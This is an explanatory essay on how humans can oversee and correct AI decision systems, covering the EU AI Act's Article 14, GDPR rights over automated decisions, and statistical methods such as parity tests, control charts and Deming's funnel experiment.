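# Correcting an AI system from knowledge of how it generally works, without checking each output

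## What does it mean to correct a system without checking each output?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A person can examine each output (each decision, score, answer or action the system produces), or learn how the system generally works and change it when its overall behaviour looks wrong. Checking each output is slow, and nobody can do it for a system that produces thousands an hour, so it matters in practice how much the second method can achieve.

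Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, argues that an overseer who aims only to correct an AI system's defective operation for the future generally does not need to follow specific processes. Oversight based on knowledge of the system's "general method of operation", parameters and trends "may prove sufficient". Wojdyło makes this argument in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis of the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system or stop it. In the same article, Wojdyło recommends adding closer monitoring as the standard arrangement.

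The article's example is an AI system that decides employees' pay rises. The overseer checks only that the system keeps to a defined level of parity across the staff, without analysing individual decisions. Suppose a firm has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the system has given the men an average rise of 3% and the women 2%, though nothing about their jobs accounts for the gap. The overseer can tell from the averages that something is wrong. She can look for the input or setting responsible and have it changed before next year's round. However, she cannot say which women should have had more, and she cannot stop this year's rises if they have already been paid.

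Correcting a single output and correcting the system are separate aims, and achieving one does not achieve the other. A manager who overturns an unfair decision protects one employee but leaves the system unchanged, while an overseer who removes the cause of the gap protects next year's employees but has not yet helped this year's. Wojdyło's claim is only about correcting later outputs. When an output's effect is irreversible, Wojdyło reaches the opposite conclusion, that someone must check each case before the effect occurs.

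### Who can change an output, and when

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the three models of human oversight in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission that year. Human-in-the-loop means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which the document calls "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. In the pay example, a manager who must sign every rise is in the loop, a personnel officer who monitors the rises and can halt one is on the loop, and a director who reviews parity once a year and decides whether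 to keep the system is in command.

These definitions overlap. The European Commission includes the ability to override a single decision in being in command, and a person can hardly override a decision without knowing about it. Wojdyło therefore narrows the term, assuming for the sake of argument that a human in command supervises only the system's aggregate operation. The claim about general knowledge depends on that narrower sense.

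Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Instead of using the picture of a loop, they ask what would happen if the human did nothing. If no output could take effect, the human is a necessary part of each decision, which they compare to a gate. If the system would produce its output anyway, but the human could prevent or modify that output or change the process behind it, the role is corrective, like a switch. By this test, a person who must approve a computer's action before it happens is a gate and a person who has a limited time to veto it is a switch, although a well-known scale of automation treats the two arrangements as neighbouring steps. A person can be a gate while knowing very little about what they approve. For example, a manager who signs 2,000 pay rises without reading them is still necessary to each one.

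Wojdyło's overseer is a switch by this test. What a switch can accomplish depends on when someone uses it, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings. Correction is synchronous when the human can act before a given output takes effect. It is asynchronous when the human reviews daily logs or weekly audits and then adjusts parameters or has the system retrained. It is anticipatory when the human sets limits before the system operates. Emergency braking in a car shows the use of anticipatory correction, since the braking happens too fast for a driver to intervene, yet somebody can choose the sensitivity threshold beforehand and revise it in the light of how the car behaves. (Baum and Laux suggest that limits of this kind may stay workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to review.)

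Delayed correction can change the process that produces decisions, but not a decision already made. An output can only be changed before it takes effect, and someone reviewing logs is looking at outputs that took effect days or weeks ago. She can change only what persists from one run of the system to the next: the settings, the data, the trained model, and the rules about when to use it. Later outputs depend on these, so changing them alters later outputs. The firm may later pay an employee the missing money, but that is a new decision that makes up for the old one, and the employee still went without the money in the meantime.

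Baum and Laux classify a review by whether the decisions have taken effect, not by how much time has passed. If the firm holds all 2,000 decisions until somebody has reviewed the batch, the review counts as synchronous "with latency", because nothing has taken effect yet. A parity check on the held batch could then stop a bad round of rises from going out, even though the overseer has read none of the decisions. She would have to block the fair ones along with the unfair ones, because she can't tell from the average which are which. So when outputs can wait, general knowledge can sometimes be used for prevention too, in this blunt way.

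### What general knowledge consists of

"General method, parameters and trends" combines three kinds of knowledge that a person may have separately. The first is knowledge of the system's design and settings, including its inputs, thresholds and purpose. The second is knowledge of its internal mechanism, the computation that turns inputs into outputs. The third is knowledge of its trends over many outputs, such as the average pay rise for women. An employer might know from the manual that the pay system considers length of service and performance ratings, and know from the records that women receive less, without knowing that the trained model treats a break in service as a sign of poor performance.

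In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and input data. Having one form does not guarantee having another, but Creel holds that a single form can be enough for a particular goal. This partly supports Wojdyło, since an overseer with a limited goal may not need to know everything about every run.

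A person can have every parameter of a machine learning model, in the literal sense, and still lack the knowledge of its general method that Wojdyło's argument relies on. Creel points out that a learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the one that the training produces. Engineers can understand the first well without understanding the second. Given a neural network's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) and an image, they could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron and predict how the network will classify the image, but they would still not know why it arrives at that classification or how much each neuron contributed.

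Creel treats the run separately because some faults do not appear in the algorithm or the code. For example, when scientists send telescopes up on balloons to measure cosmic microwave background radiation, cosmic rays strike the equipment and flip bits in the stored data. This corrupts the data even if the algorithm and code are correct, so to pinpoint the error one has to know the hardware and the state of the data in that run. The other example is software used in bail and sentencing to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its scores often rely on the number of prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the scores will be skewed too. To find the skew, one has to know how the data were collected and how they are distributed, because it is not visible in the program.

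These examples count less against Wojdyło than they first seem to. A fault that is invisible in the code may still be found without examining outputs one by one. Each risk score may look plausible by itself, but comparing scores and arrest patterns across groups reveals the skew, and this comparison gives general, statistical knowledge of the system. The balloon case is harder because locating a particular flipped bit requires information about a particular run. Even so, the engineers used a general remedy, which was hardware that is less susceptible to bit flips and can detect and repair those that occur. To choose it, they had to know that cosmic rays cause such errors, but they didn't have to inspect every measurement.

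Correcting a system without checking each output still requires a usable record of the outputs, because a description of the system cannot answer every question about it. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) separates questions that the structure of a system settles from questions that need records of actual runs, or statistics over those records. It compares the description to a manual in a drawer and the records to a wall of live gauges. One needs the manual to interpret the gauges, but it cannot replace them. Questions about trends need the records. The overseer in the pay example can compute parity without any human reading the list of 2,000 rises, but something must have recorded them all.

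Brännström and colleagues applied their method to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. The tool interviews candidates by chat and scores most of them automatically, but sends a minority to human evaluators. The results don't show the recruiter which candidates were scored by which route. Human evaluators consider earlier answers when scoring later ones, while the automated scoring treats each answer independently. A recruiter who relies on the general rule that the AI scores the candidates will be right about most of them and wrong about the rest, without being able to tell which, and that could matter to a rejected candidate. The researchers discovered the problem by mapping the whole process, without going through the candidates one by one. Marking each score with its route would remove the ambiguity for all later candidates.

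The same assessment shows that someone can know how a tool works without knowing the process around it. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the tool into the municipality's procedure. The lightest and the fullest use identical software. In the lightest, recruiters still assess everyone who meets the hard requirements, whereas in the fullest, candidates below a cut-off in the tool's ranking are eliminated before a human assessor sees them.

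### Lasting faults and passing ones

Whether general knowledge can help also depends on the type of fault. A systematic defect has a lasting cause in the system and keeps producing bad outputs until someone removes that cause, as when the pay model marks down everyone with a break in service. A one-off error has a cause peculiar to a single run, as when a clerk mistypes one woman's performance rating and she gets no rise. If she was due 2%, the error lowers the average rise for the 1,000 women by 0.002 percentage points, which is too little to show up in a parity check. The model also has nothing in it to correct for the future, so someone at the firm has to look at her case to get her the money she is owed.

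A single bad output often doesn't show whether its cause is a one-off error or a lasting defect. If an employee returning from parental leave is paid nothing, the cause may be a typing mistake in her record or a rule that affects everyone returning from that leave, and her payslip would look the same either way. To find out, someone has to look for a cause that persists, for instance by correcting her record and running the system again, or by checking whether other employees in her position were also unpaid. Sometimes a one-off error also has a lasting cause. Each bit flipped by a cosmic ray is a one-off error, but the hardware's exposure to cosmic rays is a lasting condition that engineers can address. Likewise, a single typing mistake is an accident, even if a defect in the data-entry form makes such mistakes more likely.

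General correction can therefore lower the rate of one-off errors without catching the ones that remain. For those, Wojdyło allows a human to check only some results when the effects are reversible: the results that people challenge, and a selection tested periodically whether or not anyone has challenged them.

### What the claim requires

Wojdyło's claim, then, is about systematic defects, and it holds only under four conditions that the article does not list. People must be able to detect the defect from the general view, identify its cause, and change that cause, and the harm the system does in the meantime must be tolerable.

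Detection depends on what the overseer chooses to measure. Comparing men's pay with women's will not reveal that the system underpays employees over 55. Having the source code does not ensure detection either. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors by running the same model through two standard software packages and comparing the results. Cosmologists had been unaware of the errors even though the packages were widely used. The scientists needed a second package to make this comparison, and the owner of a pay system may not have a second system to compare it with.

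Finding the cause is a further step, and often a harder one. A gap of one percentage point between men and women could come from biased ratings by managers or from the model's treatment of career breaks, which need different remedies. Google researchers faced a milder version of this problem with an image classifier. When they generated pictures of what the network associated with the word "dumbbell", the dumbbells had arms attached, presumably because the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel thinks it unlikely that the engineers would have discovered this from the pattern of correct classifications alone. They discovered it by probing the model itself, which is some evidence that an overseer who knows the trends but not the mechanism can be unable to find the cause.

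An overseer who knows the cause of a defect may still be unable to fix it. In the dumbbell case it was hard to say which neurons to alter, and Creel reports that researchers with problems of this kind typically retrain the system, perhaps on added pictures without arms. An employer that bought its pay system usually cannot retrain it. Under the AI Act, the employer is the deployer, which uses the system, and the company that developed it and put it on the market is the provider. The deployer may be able to adjust settings but have to ask the provider for deeper changes. It can also switch the system off, which Wojdyło counts as a form of correction for the future. An overseer who is willing to do this needs only to detect the defect, not to know its cause, but she loses the system's good outputs along with the bad.

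The last condition is about the delay before a correction takes effect. If a defect produces *r* bad outputs a day, and the overseer needs *d* days to notice it and *f* days to get it fixed, then *r* × (*d* + *f*) bad outputs go out before the fix. That number may be acceptable for pay rises, since the firm can work out what it owes and pay it, but it may not be for irreversible outputs, however good the eventual repair. An overseer who relies on trends cannot reduce *d* to zero unless the outputs can be held until she has examined them, because a trend in live decisions becomes visible only after enough of them have gone wrong.

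## Does the law require awareness of each decision?

Wojdyło's claim began as a reading of the EU's AI Act, which has no general rule that somebody must know about each decision a high-risk system makes. The Act requires that people be able to step in, and how much they need to know depends on what they may have to do. However, for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, it usually requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Data protection law is separate and already applies. It protects the person affected by a single decision, whose needs differ from those of someone trying to correct the system.

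The Act's duty of human oversight covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, these include tools for managing workers, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Wojdyło's two main examples, software that sets pay rises and software that polices an exam, are both high-risk.

### What an overseer must know under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Its fourth paragraph has five points on what overseers must be able to do, none of which expressly requires them to examine every output (European Commission, *Article 14*, online text as of 27 July 2026). Much of the argument is about how much a person has to know to actually have these abilities.

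Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions. General knowledge of the system is enough for most of this. The overseer of a pay system can learn from its documentation that it is unreliable for staff with less than a year's service, and she can watch the averages. But an anomaly may be a single output, such as one pay rise of 400%. If software lists the outliers, she can find it without reading all 2,000 decisions, though she then has to look at that decision.

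Point (b) is about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so it requires the overseer to know something about her own habits. It particularly mentions systems that give people recommendations to decide on, where the danger is that the person simply agrees. An overseer who sees only averages has no single recommendation to agree with, but she may trust her dashboard too readily.

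Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. If the pay system gives an employee a "retention risk" of 0.7, the overseer must know whether that is a probability, a rank or a number on some arbitrary scale. Once she has learned this, she can apply it to every later score.

The remaining points are about powers. Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Wojdyło's argument depends on the fact that the power in point (e) applies to the whole system, rather than to a situation or an output as in point (d).

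### The power to stop the system

The claim that general knowledge may be enough concerns only the power to intervene in a system or stop it. In the In Principle article, Wojdyło reasons that point (e) does not require a human in the loop, because a person can stop a system without taking part in each of its decisions. Someone who monitors the system as it runs can use a stop button, and Wojdyło calls this on-the-loop arrangement the safest way to comply. But the provision does not explicitly require that the overseer be able to intervene in every process before it has effects. Wojdyło does not rule out that it aims only to let people correct faulty operation for the future, including by halting the system. On that reading, general knowledge of the system may be enough, and so may human-in-command oversight.

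The wording gives the reading some support, since the overseer interrupts the operation of the system. A director who learns that last year's pay rises were skewed can have the software switched off before the next round without looking at any employee's file.

Two other features of Article 14 count against Wojdyło's reading. Oversight under the second paragraph aims to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and a stop that comes after the harm can prevent only later harm. Also, the requirement that a system halt "in a safe state" matters most when the system is doing something dangerous. Someone who only reads a surgical robot's monthly statistics would not know when to stop it during an operation. The reading therefore seems reasonable for systems whose harm builds up slowly and can be put right, but weak for systems that can injure someone within seconds.

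### The power to override a particular decision

Wojdyło prefers a reading of point (d) that lets the provider comply either by making the outputs reversible or by making sure that people can decide not to use the system in a given situation. On the other reading, the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output is a separate requirement, so nobody may build a high-risk system whose outputs are irreversible. Wojdyło thinks this cannot be right, because many high-risk systems have such outputs, including some medical devices and systems that run critical infrastructure or sort alarm calls.

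When an output is irreversible, the only option left is to decide not to use the system. Someone has to make that decision before the output takes effect, and to do so they must know that the situation has arisen. Wojdyło concludes that in such cases oversight must happen beforehand and cover every process. A human in command cannot meet this requirement, and neither can someone who reviews a selection of cases or learns of each one as it takes effect.

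The In Principle article illustrates this with an AI system that watches several thousand students during an exam, looks for prohibited behaviour, and can remove a student automatically. Wojdyło treats removal as irreversible because the student loses the chance to take the exam. The overseer must learn of each intended removal before it happens and have enough time to examine the case, which Wojdyło thinks is realistic.

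Suppose, for example, that 4,000 students sit a three-hour exam and the system proposes to remove 1% of them, or 40 students. If each case takes five minutes to examine, the reviewers have 200 minutes of work, which two people could do during the exam unless the cases all arrive together. They do not have to examine the 3,960 students whom the system leaves alone. If the system proposed to remove 20%, the same work would need at least 23 people. The workload therefore depends much more on the number of irreversible outputs than on the number of students the system watches.

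General knowledge cannot replace this check. Suppose the overseer knows from past exams that one proposed removal in ten is a mistake. She can expect about four mistakes among the 40, but she does not know which ones they are. She may also know that the system tends to mistake a nervous tic for a signal to another student, and she can have that corrected before the next exam, but a student wrongly sent out today will still have missed this morning's exam.

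Wojdyło classes this arrangement as a strict form of on-the-loop oversight. Under Baum and Laux's test, the overseer is in the loop if the student stays until the overseer confirms the removal. She is on the loop if the removal goes ahead after three minutes unless she objects. A student may then have to leave only because the overseer was busy with another case.

An exam board could also have the software only mark the incident and let the student finish, then decide afterwards whether to count the paper. The output would then be reversible, so lighter oversight would be enough. This fits Wojdyło's general view that providers should adapt the system's architecture to the Act's requirements, even if this makes the system somewhat slower. The approach is harder to apply to critical infrastructure, where Wojdyło concedes that checking each process in advance may be very difficult. If a control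 system has to act within milliseconds, waiting for a person may cause an accident.

### How much room "proportionate" leaves

The Act does not require the same intensity of oversight for every system. Measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the five points apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło takes "proportionate" to mean that the intensity can vary, so people might monitor a low-risk system only at intervals but a highly autonomous one constantly. Wojdyło takes "appropriate" to mean that the measures should suit the kind of system, but warns against using the word as an excuse to drop a measure altogether. However the measures are adjusted, people must still actually oversee the system and be able to halt it and to prevent or reverse its undesirable effects.

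Article 14 itself specifies how much checking is required only for remote biometric identification. Under its fifth paragraph, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a photograph on a watch list, two people must each confirm the match, but they need not check the faces that matched nobody. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Even then, police searching recorded footage may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

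This special rule supports Wojdyło's view that Article 14 contains no general duty to check each output, because the legislators wrote such a duty for only one kind of system. The support is limited, though, since requiring two people to confirm an output is compatible with a weaker general expectation that one person should know of it.

Wojdyło's In Principle article describes human-in-command oversight as a minimum and says organisations should normally add on-the-loop monitoring. Wojdyło considers a human in the loop mandatory for remote biometric identification and for systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime. The claim that general knowledge suffices is therefore a possible reading of one point in a list, and Wojdyło presents the whole analysis as only one way of interpreting the Act.

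### The duty to watch the system over time

Article 14 obliges providers to make oversight possible, but it is less clear whether deployers, the firms that use the systems, must carry it out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Wojdyło argues that deployers must oversee their systems, although the Act contains no plain statement of this duty. The instructions have to describe the oversight measures, so following the instructions includes applying them, and the Act's preamble treats oversight as necessary for safety.

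Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. A parity report could give them that reason without anyone examining an individual employee's case. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, which must be at least six months. A firm that reviews its pay rises once a year will need to keep them for longer than six months, because half of the year's logs may otherwise be gone when the review begins.

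After selling a system, providers have a parallel duty under the European Commission's *Article 72* to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, in the preamble, gives the purposes as improving the system and taking corrective action in good time. This is correction for the future, which the Act explicitly requires.

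Article 72 slightly weakens Wojdyło's reading of the stop power, because if other provisions already secure later correction, the power to stop may exist for something more immediate. But both articles can serve future correction without either being redundant. Article 72 binds the company that developed the system, while Article 14 equips the people who use it, and an employer may need to stop a system whose provider is slow to react.

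To compare groups, an overseer also needs to know who belongs to which group. EU law treats data on ethnic origin and health as special categories, which it protects more strictly than data on a person's sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must limit access to the data and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. An employer may therefore be allowed to use health data to find out whether its pay system disadvantages disabled staff, but the provision does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

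### What the person affected is owed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers individual decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

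The EU's Court of Justice has read both provisions broadly. In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused an applicant a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would lack the information to give one.

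In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

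Someone who oversees the whole system may never need an explanation of this kind. If an employee returns from parental leave and gets no pay rise, and the decision falls under Article 22, her employer must explain to her how the system used her data. The explanation might be that five more months of recorded service would have brought her 2%. The overseer can discover the gap between men and women, and have it corrected, without knowing this about her. The employee gains little from hearing that the average gap was one percentage point. She needs to know what happened in her own case, or in Creel's terms to have some knowledge of the particular run, and she needs to reach someone who can change the result.

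Even so, the GDPR does not always require a person to look at a decision before it takes effect. Where an exception applies, the organisation can automate the decision completely, and a human has to consider the case only if the person affected asks. This gives less protection to people who do not know that software made the decision, or who have no reason to suspect that it was wrong. The AI Act helps with the first problem, since Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in many such decisions.

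Baum and Laux doubt that putting a human into each decision protects people well. They argue that a human who is merely present in the chain can satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, even by approving everything without thinking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, so the people overseeing the system must be prepared and able to intervene. Well-run on-the-loop oversight may therefore protect people better than routinely signing off on each decision.

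This is a fair criticism of the wording, but practice under the GDPR is stricter. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it. Similarly, in *SCHUFA*, the score could fall under Article 22 even though a human lender made the formal decision.

Baum and Laux also compare good monitoring with bad checking, which leaves open how monitoring compares with a reviewer who has the time and authority to read each file properly. Aggregate oversight can also leave individuals unprotected, since a pay system can reach perfect parity overall and still underpay a particular woman. Because a late review cannot change decisions already made, Baum and Laux's argument mainly supports an overseer who can step in before a decision takes effect. It supports one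 who only reads the yearly figures much less, unless the people affected can also challenge the decisions.

### When the rules apply and who will settle their meaning

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European Union legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

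A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged pay system from 2026 without Article 14 ever applying to it. This may also give providers a reason to prefer smaller repairs, because redesigning a system to remove a serious defect could bring it under the Act.

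The Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines on Article 14. In May 2026 it published *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, which deal only with whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements for such systems to later guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. An employer therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by having a manager sign each pay rise. Commission guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

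Technical standards may matter sooner, because a system that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). How authorities will test compliance is also undecided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A provider might pass a checklist by showing that it has a stop button and a trained person to press it. In an experiment, testers could plant a defect in the system and see whether a person who knows only its settings and trends notices in time.

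## Which defects show in the pattern, and which only in a single output?

Some planted defects are invisible in each output but obvious in the average, while others ruin the outputs a few people receive and hardly change the average. Whether an overseer who knows only a system's settings and trends would notice a defect depends partly on how many outputs she has and how she groups them.

### A gap that no single decision reveals

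Suppose the pay system now decides only who gets a rise. It gives one to 50% of men and 40% of women, although the two groups are equally deserving. In a firm with 200 of each, 120 women are refused. If the system treated women as it treats men, it would refuse only 100, so about 20 women were wrongly refused. Nobody can tell from the outcomes which 20 they were, because any of the 120 might have been refused anyway.

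The simplest measure of the gap is the ratio of the two rates, 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. As a rule of thumb, the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The pay system is exactly on that threshold, so it would just pass. However, the ratio does not reflect how many people are involved. A firm that gives rises to five of its ten men and four of its ten women also has a ratio of 0.80, and one more rise for a woman would close the gap.

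To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the overseer can divide it by the amount of variation to expect from chance alone:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the combined rate, which is 0.45. With 50 men and 50 women, the denominator is about 0.0995 and z is about 1.0. A fair system would produce a gap at least this large 32% of the time, so the overseer has little reason to suspect the system is unfair. With 200 of each, z is about 2.0, and a fair system would produce such a gap only 4% of the time. With 1,000 of each, z is about 4.5, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

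Even with 200 men and 200 women, a firm whose system has true rates of 50% and 40% will get a z above the conventional threshold of 1.96 only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it needs about 390 of each. A firm with 50 men and 50 women would need nearly eight yearly rounds, and more in practice, because decisions about the same staff in successive years are not independent. Its overseer may never find the defect from her own figures. The provider could find it much sooner by pooling data from many customers.

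In a very large firm, even a small gap can give a high z. With 100,000 men and 100,000 women, rates of 50% and 49% also give a z of about 4.5. That gap is almost certainly real, but it is a tenth the size of the earlier one. An overseer therefore needs to know both z and the size of the gap.

### A severe fault that the average hides

Suppose a firm has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a fair system would give rises to half of each. The firm's system denies rises to all 20 women who have just returned from parental leave, about ten of whom should have got one. If the firm awards a fixed number of rises and those ten go to other women, the rate for women stays at exactly 50%, and a comparison of men with women shows no gap. Even if nobody gets the ten rises, the women's rate falls only to 49%, and the gap is well within what chance would produce (z = 0.45).

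The overseer would find the fault immediately if she calculated the rate for returning employees separately. If each of them had a 50% chance of a rise, the probability that all 20 would be refused is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Monitoring by subgroup means calculating the same statistic for each group that the system might treat differently, which can reveal faults that don't show in the overall figure.

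Comparing refusal rates between groups works less well when the groups are small or numerous. If only four women had returned from leave, a fair system with a 50% refusal rate would refuse all four one time in 16. If the overseer checks 100 groups and investigates any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, she should expect about five false alarms. She can avoid most of these by lowering the threshold to 0.05%, but then even refusing everyone in a group of fewer than 11 people would not trigger an investigation. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as part-time work or recent leave, make 1,024 possible combinations, so a firm with 2,000 employees would average about two people in each.

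The overseer therefore has to choose which groups to examine, and a single output can help her choose. If a refused employee complains and mentions that she has just come back from leave, the overseer has a reason to calculate the refusal rate for employees returning from leave, which nobody had calculated before. If the employee is the only one in that group, there is no rate to calculate and someone has to read her file.

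### Telling a change from ordinary variation

An overseer also has to decide whether a system has changed since last month, even though its figures would vary a little anyway. Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories illustrated it by asking the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly. No two will be identical, but one person's letters vary within a range that distinguishes them from someone else's. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

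Shewhart attributed ordinary variation to chance causes, the many influences that are always present in a process. Other variation has an assignable cause that somebody can find and remove, such as a broken machine. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who popularised these ideas, called the two kinds common and special causes.

A control chart separates the two kinds of defect. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes it as a plot of a measurement over time, with a centre line at the normal average and a limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. Suppose a credit-scoring system handles 900 applications a week and normally refuses 10%. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900), or one percentage point, so the limits are 7% and 13%. The overseer would leave the system alone after a week with 12% refusals, but after a week with 15% she would look for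 a cause, perhaps a corrupted data feed.

If the measurements follow a normal distribution, chance alone puts a point outside these limits 0.27% of the time, or about one false alarm every 370 weeks. NIST calls the usual standard arbitrary, since the right limits depend on how much risk of a needless search the managers will accept. A chart can also show trouble when every point is inside the limits. If 25 weeks in a row are above the centre line and the next five are below it, something has probably changed.

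Because the chart is set to give so few false alarms, it also misses some special causes. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes a classroom exercise in which students count the red sweets in small bags of M&Ms, with the red ones standing for defects. Three students secretly receive larger bags, and the class has to find this special cause. On one class's chart, only one of the three larger bags stood out.

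A more serious limitation is that a control chart compares a system with its own past. If the credit system has always refused 10% of applicants when it should refuse 8%, the excess is part of the baseline and the chart looks normal. A systematic defect can therefore be a common cause. Deming made this point with another exercise, in which workers dip paddles into a bin of red and white beads and are blamed for every red one. Olsen explains that only the managers can reduce the number of red beads, because only they can change the process. A chart is good at detecting a defect introduced by a software update, but to detect one that was there from the start, the overseer has to compare the system with an outside standard, such as the rate at which accepted borrowers repay.

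### Why adjusting after every error makes a stable process worse

An overseer who reacts to each bad output can do harm even when every reaction seems sensible. Deming demonstrated this with a funnel experiment that he credited to the statistician Lloyd Nelson. Someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target, and after each drop may move the funnel to make up for the miss.

Put the target at zero and let the funnel's position before drop k be aₖ. The marble lands at xₖ = aₖ + εₖ, where the random errors εₖ are independent of one another, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If nobody touches the funnel, it stays at zero and the landing points have variance σ². Now suppose that the operator cancels each miss by moving the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction:

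aₖ₊₁ = aₖ − xₖ = aₖ − (aₖ + εₖ) = −εₖ

The next marble then lands at

xₖ₊₁ = εₖ₊₁ − εₖ

The two errors are independent, so their variances add to σ² + σ² = 2σ². The operator has doubled the variance, because moving the funnel adds the last drop's random error to the next drop. The Deming Institute uses Deming's word "tampering" for changes made without first studying why a process varies. A bank manager would be tampering if she lowered the credit threshold whenever the system refused a good applicant and raised it whenever the system accepted a bad one.

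Another rule Olsen describes is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. The landing points then follow a random walk and drift further and further from the target. Olsen compares this to an operator who matches each item's colour to the one before and never goes back to the original. A pay system that the firm retrained every year on its own previous decisions might drift similarly.

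A biased system is still worth correcting. If the funnel is mounted crookedly, so that every marble lands a distance b to one side in addition to its random error, the average squared miss without adjustment is b² + σ². Adjusting after every drop removes the bias but still gives 2σ², which is better than doing nothing if b is larger than σ. It is usually better still to drop n marbles, average the misses, and move the funnel once. The average squared miss is then σ² + σ²/n, which is only 1.04σ² after 25 drops, although the bias remains uncorrected during those 25 drops.

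This favours Wojdyło's kind of overseer, since the average of many outputs is a better guide to a lasting bias than the latest output. But a bias that keeps changing needs repeated adjustment. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the conditions under which control increases variance are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. Smaller adjustments also add less variance. If the operator corrects a fraction λ of each miss, the same derivation gives a long-run variance of 2σ²/(2 − λ) in a stable process. Correcting a fifth of each miss adds only 11% to the variance and still removes a constant bias over time.

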